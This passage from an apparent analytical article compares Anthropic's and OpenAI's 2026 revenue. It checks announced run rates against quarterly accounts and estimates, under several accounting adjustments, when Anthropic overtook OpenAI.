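Epoch AI chooses independently of both companies which reports to trust and how to date them, but it doesn't measure revenue. It has no access to customers' payments or the companies' books, and it cautions that individual figures are not completely reliable because companies sometimes make false claims and may follow different accounting practices. A database entry for Anthropic's $30 billion therefore repeats Anthropic's announcement, and citing both does not give the claim a second source.

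The figures are hard to date. In a May comparison of revenue per employee, Epoch AI noted that the companies report their numbers sporadically and at different times, and that a staff count published on one day may be months old. The documentation for the $50 billion record lists its source as published on 8 September, three weeks before the date the figure applies to. The Financial Times published the report on 8 October, so someone probably entered the wrong month.

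When Epoch AI estimated AI companies' revenue for 2023 and 2024, it assumed with 90% confidence that a press report was accurate to within about 30% on the amount and two weeks on the date. Two weeks of Anthropic's growth in March 2026 came to about 21%, nearly as much as its reported lead over OpenAI. The companies themselves reported the April figures, so the errors should be smaller, but a ranking based only on press reports would have been unreliable that month.

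The accounting difference affects any figure Epoch AI calculates from the database. The revenue-per-employee comparison, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, gave roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. Reducing Anthropic's figure by 10% gives $12.6 million, which is still far more than OpenAI's. The April ranking is more sensitive to the accounting difference because the companies' total revenues were much closer.

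The February projection is the only part of this work that did not depend on the April announcements. It gave reason to expect Anthropic to catch up with OpenAI within about a year, before Anthropic published its $30 billion figure. That makes it less surprising that Anthropic might have passed OpenAI in the spring, but the projection used the same unadjusted figures, so it cannot show whether Anthropic was ahead when both companies' revenue is counted the same way.

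## What the quarterly accounts later showed

By mid-November, revenue figures for the first three quarters of 2026 had come out for both companies. Each covers three months, compared with the four weeks or so behind the April run rates. OpenAI had more revenue in the first quarter, and Anthropic had more in the second and third:

| Recognized revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic relative to OpenAI |
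|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.731 billion | about $5.7 billion | 83% |
| April to June | $11.555 billion | about $6.7 billion | 172% |
| July to September | $16.956 billion | about $10 billion | 170% |
| Nine months | $33.242 billion | about $22.4 billion | 148% |

### Where the figures come from

Anthropic's numbers come from its S-1 and the November amendment. Sacra lists all three quarters to the nearest million dollars.

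OpenAI hasn't published quarterly accounts, so its figures come from the press. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026) summarized a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had told investors its revenue rose 18%, from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second. In May, The Information had reported first-quarter revenue of "nearly" $6 billion, which is probably the same figure rounded up.

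The Information first reported the third-quarter figure in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, citing one person familiar with the matter. A Bloomberg article, republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), added that OpenAI had given investors its results on a call on 10 November. According to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), The Wall Street Journal also saw documents on the quarter.

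None of Anthropic's 2026 figures is audited. Rijo notes that the interim statements in the amended S-1 are labeled unaudited, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) says the same of the third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's most recent audited total is $4.585 billion for 2025, and its audited 2026 accounts are due early next year. OpenAI's quarterly figures are presumably unaudited too, and outsiders can't read the documents they come from.

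Albergotti had warned in April that leaked revenue numbers hardly ever match the ones companies later publish, but the leaked figures for Anthropic's first three quarters were all within 2% of those it filed. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported $4.8 billion for the first quarter. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) followed in August. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, cites press reports from mid-October that put the third quarter at $16.8 billion. This doesn't prove that the leaks about OpenAI are as accurate, but Anthropic's $4.9 billion lead in the second quarter was far larger than a 2% error could explain.

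Better figures for OpenAI may be months away. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its initial public offering and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by going public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day at just over $97.

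OpenAI filed for an offering on 8 June, a week after Anthropic, according to PitchBook (2026), but has not gone ahead with it. In September, Sam Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). On 1 December, EconoTimes reported that the offering was expected in the first half of 2027 (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). OpenAI is also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately. A company can keep its registration statement confidential until about two weeks before it starts pitching the shares to investors, so OpenAI's accounts may not appear until shortly before the sale.

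### Checking the $30 billion

The first-quarter accounts are a check on Anthropic's April announcement. If its run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion at the start of April, its revenue for the quarter should be about a quarter of its average run rate over those three months.

The average depends on the path. If the run rate rose by the same number of dollars each week, the average was halfway between $9 billion and $30 billion:

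($9 billion + $30 billion) ÷ 2 = $19.5 billion a year, or $4.9 billion for the quarter

If it rose by the same percentage each week, it spent more of the quarter at low levels, and the average was lower:

($30 billion − $9 billion) ÷ ln(30 ÷ 9) = $17.4 billion a year, or $4.4 billion for the quarter

Anthropic booked $4.731 billion in revenue, which is between the two. With a starting run rate of $9 billion, that revenue implies a run rate at the end of March of about $29 billion on the first path and $34 billion on the second.

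The test would detect a large exaggeration. If $8 billion of the $30 billion had come from sales that never happened, the run rate would have risen only to $22 billion, and revenue for the quarter would have been between $3.6 billion and $3.9 billion. Anthropic booked at least $800 million more than that.

The run rate had passed $30 billion by 6 April but may have been lower on 31 March. If it was $28 billion at the end of the quarter, the same calculation gives $4.2 billion to $4.6 billion, slightly less than Anthropic booked. Run rates trail current sales by about two weeks, and adjusting for that lag, as in the earlier check of Zitron's total, gives about $4.8 billion, within 2% of the figure in the accounts.

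Anthropic's later run rates were also consistent with its quarterly accounts. Its second-quarter revenue was $46 billion annualized, and in May it announced a run rate of more than $47 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $68 billion annualized, and its run rate at the end of July was more than $65 billion. If the company had been basing its run rates on unusually good weeks, its quarterly revenue would have fallen well short of them.

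The quarterly figures also support OpenAI's claim to be making $2 billion a month. Its annualized revenue was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025. If that rose steadily to $24 billion by the end of March, first-quarter revenue would have been $5.7 billion, which is the amount OpenAI reported to investors. Its second-quarter revenue was equivalent to $27 billion a year, so it can't have had a large, lasting jump in sales in March that it didn't disclose.

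None of this shows whether Anthropic should have counted its cloud partners' cut. The S-1 and the April run rate both count cloud sales gross, so any overstatement would be in both numbers. If Dresser was right that the partners' cut made up 27% of Anthropic's revenue, and that share stayed the same all quarter, the net run rate would have risen from $6.6 billion to $22 billion. That implies net quarterly revenue of $3.2 billion to $3.6 billion. Taking 27% off the booked revenue leaves $3.5 billion, so the two figures match as well as they did before the deduction.

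The accounts show that customers really were spending this much, which Zitron had doubted, but they don't resolve Dresser's complaint about how much of that spending belonged in the total.

### The adjustments applied to each quarter

The quarterly figures can still help with that complaint, because the disputed adjustments were only just large enough to reverse the ranking in April. Applying them to the first two quarters gives these results:

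| Basis | Anthropic, first quarter | OpenAI, first quarter | Anthropic, second quarter | OpenAI, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As each company reported | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Both net, with the 6–10% reduction from Axios | $4.3–4.4 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.4–10.9 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Both net, with Dresser's 27% | $3.5 billion | $5.7 billion | $8.4 billion | $6.7 billion |
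| Both gross, with Albergotti's figure | $4.7 billion | up to $7.7 billion | $11.6 billion | up to $8.7 billion |

OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic in the first quarter on every basis. Deducting a fifth of OpenAI's revenue for its payments to Microsoft would leave about $4.6 billion, slightly more than Anthropic had left after paying its own partners 6% to 10%.

Anthropic's revenue was higher than OpenAI's in the second quarter on every basis. Dresser gave her adjustment as $8 billion a year, which removes $2 billion from Anthropic's revenue for the quarter. Treating the adjustment as a 27% reduction instead removes $3.1 billion, and Anthropic still leads by $1.7 billion.

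Anthropic's net revenue would have equaled OpenAI's only if its cloud partners had kept 42% of its total sales. About 48% of those sales went through the partners, so they would have had to keep 88 cents of each dollar they handled, compared with 16 cents in 2025.

OpenAI would have needed another $4.9 billion in the quarter, or more than $19 billion a year, to match Anthropic's gross revenue. Each dollar Azure customers spent on OpenAI's models would have added 80 cents to OpenAI's gross revenue, so they would have had to spend at a rate of $24 billion a year, well over twice the $10 billion that Albergotti's figure implies.

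The gross comparison is slightly less certain because OpenAI stopped receiving its share of Azure sales around the end of April. Adding all of each dollar of those sales, instead of 80 cents, would raise the addition from $2 billion to at most $2.5 billion. OpenAI's total would then be at most $9.2 billion, still at least $2.4 billion below Anthropic's.

On these numbers, OpenAI is ahead in the second quarter only if one mistakenly applies both adjustments at once, which gives it $8.7 billion to Anthropic's $8.4 billion.

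Anthropic was also ahead in the third quarter. Taking 27% off its revenue leaves $12.4 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. On a gross basis, raising OpenAI's revenue by 40%, as the disputed $70 billion run rate did in September, gives $14 billion, still less than Anthropic's $17 billion.

### When Anthropic passed OpenAI

However one counts revenue, OpenAI earned more from January to March and Anthropic earned more from April to June. Quarterly totals can't show which day the ranking changed, but the run rates before and after the announcement allow an estimate.

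The first step is to estimate how fast Anthropic was growing after 6 April. On 28 May, when it announced raising $65 billion from investors, it wrote that its run rate had "crossed $47 billion earlier this month", without giving the day. One reader in meetpateltech's thread *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding at $965B post-money valuation* took this to mean early May, which would imply weekly growth of 12% or more since the $30 billion announcement. A mid-May date implies about 8% a week, and a date around 25 May about 7%.

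The second-quarter accounts fit the later dates best. If the run rate had passed $47 billion in the first days of May and then grown steadily to $65 billion at the end of July, Anthropic would have booked nearly $13 billion in the quarter. If it had passed $47 billion in mid-May, the total would have been about $12.2 billion. A date around 25 May gives $11.8 billion, the closest to the actual $11.555 billion. Growth of 7% or 8% a week is therefore a better estimate for April than the 10% a week Anthropic managed in March.

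OpenAI was growing too. Its revenue rose 18% between the first and second quarters, or a little over 1% a week. So Anthropic was gaining on it by about 6% or 7% a week.

On Albergotti's figures, Anthropic was behind on 6 April with $30 billion to OpenAI's $32 billion or $33 billion, so it had to gain 7% to 10%. On Dresser's, it had $22 billion to OpenAI's $24 billion or $25 billion and had to gain 9% to 14%. Dividing the gaps by the growth gives a delay of one to two weeks after the announcement in most cases, and about two and a half weeks in the slowest:

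| Basis | Position on 6 April | Estimated date of the overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| As each company reported | Anthropic ahead by $5–6 billion | 20–24 March |
| Both net, with the 6–10% reduction from Axios | Anthropic ahead by $2–4 billion | 25–31 March |
| Both gross, with Albergotti's figure | OpenAI ahead by up to $2–3 billion | 13–19 April |
| Both net, with Dresser's 27% | OpenAI ahead by $2–3 billion | 15–23 April |

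The March dates assume that Anthropic grew steadily between the $19 billion reported on 3 March and the $30 billion announced on 6 April, and that OpenAI's run rate was already $24 billion or $25 billion. The April dates assume that both companies grew at a constant rate after the announcement. Weekly sales are less regular than that, so any of these dates could easily be off by several days.

The April dates also depend on neither adjustment having grown faster than the revenue it applies to. This is a reasonable assumption for Anthropic, because the share of its sales that went through cloud partners was nearly the same in the first half of 2026 as in 2025. There is no equivalent evidence for OpenAI, because nobody has published its Azure sales. But to match Anthropic's $47 billion gross, OpenAI would have needed an adjustment of about $21 billion by the middle or end of May, up from $8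 billion in early April. Azure sales would have had to more than double in under two months while the rest of OpenAI's business grew by less than a tenth.

All four dates are for run rates, which lag behind current sales. Anthropic's $30 billion was based on sales in the four weeks up to the announcement. If it was growing by 7% or 8% a week, its sales on 6 April were already equivalent to $34 billion or $35 billion a year. The delay matters much less for OpenAI because it was growing slowly. Measured by that day's sales alone, Anthropic may have been level with OpenAI even after Dresser's adjustment, and slightly ahead after Albergotti's.

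The same growth rates imply that revenue for the whole of April was roughly $3 billion at Anthropic and $2.1 billion at OpenAI. Reducing Anthropic's figure by 27% leaves $2.2 billion, a lead too small to rely on. Adding a month of Albergotti's adjustment to OpenAI's figure instead gives about $2.8 billion, still less than Anthropic's unadjusted $3 billion. The second-quarter ranking therefore didn't depend only on May and June, although Anthropic's lead was much larger in those months.

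Some journalists dated the overtaking to May. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026) treated the $47 billion announcement as the point when Anthropic passed OpenAI in reported revenue. That date is about two months late by the companies' own figures, but it would have been a safe choice given doubts about the accounting. By then, Anthropic's forecast also suggested that it was ahead. On 20 May, The Information reported that the company expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, which turned out to be about 6% too low.

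### Run rates since the summer

By the summer, Anthropic would have been well ahead even after Dresser's 27% reduction, which would have lowered its July run rate from $65 billion to about $47 billion. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave his company's figure as $40 billion in an internal message in August.

OpenAI then began to grow faster. It told investors that its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September, Dina reported. The Straits Times attributed the growth to new models, price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents. OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% between the second and third quarters, while Anthropic's rose 47%, after rising 144% the quarter before. Anthropic's lead still grew in dollars, from $4.9 billion to $7 billion, but it stopped growing as a percentage of OpenAI's revenue.

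Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate was $80 billion at the end of October. Anthropic had left that figure blank in its 2 November amendment. A 27% reduction would bring the estimate to about $58 billion. If OpenAI kept growing in October as quickly as it had since mid-August, its run rate would also have been about $58 billion.
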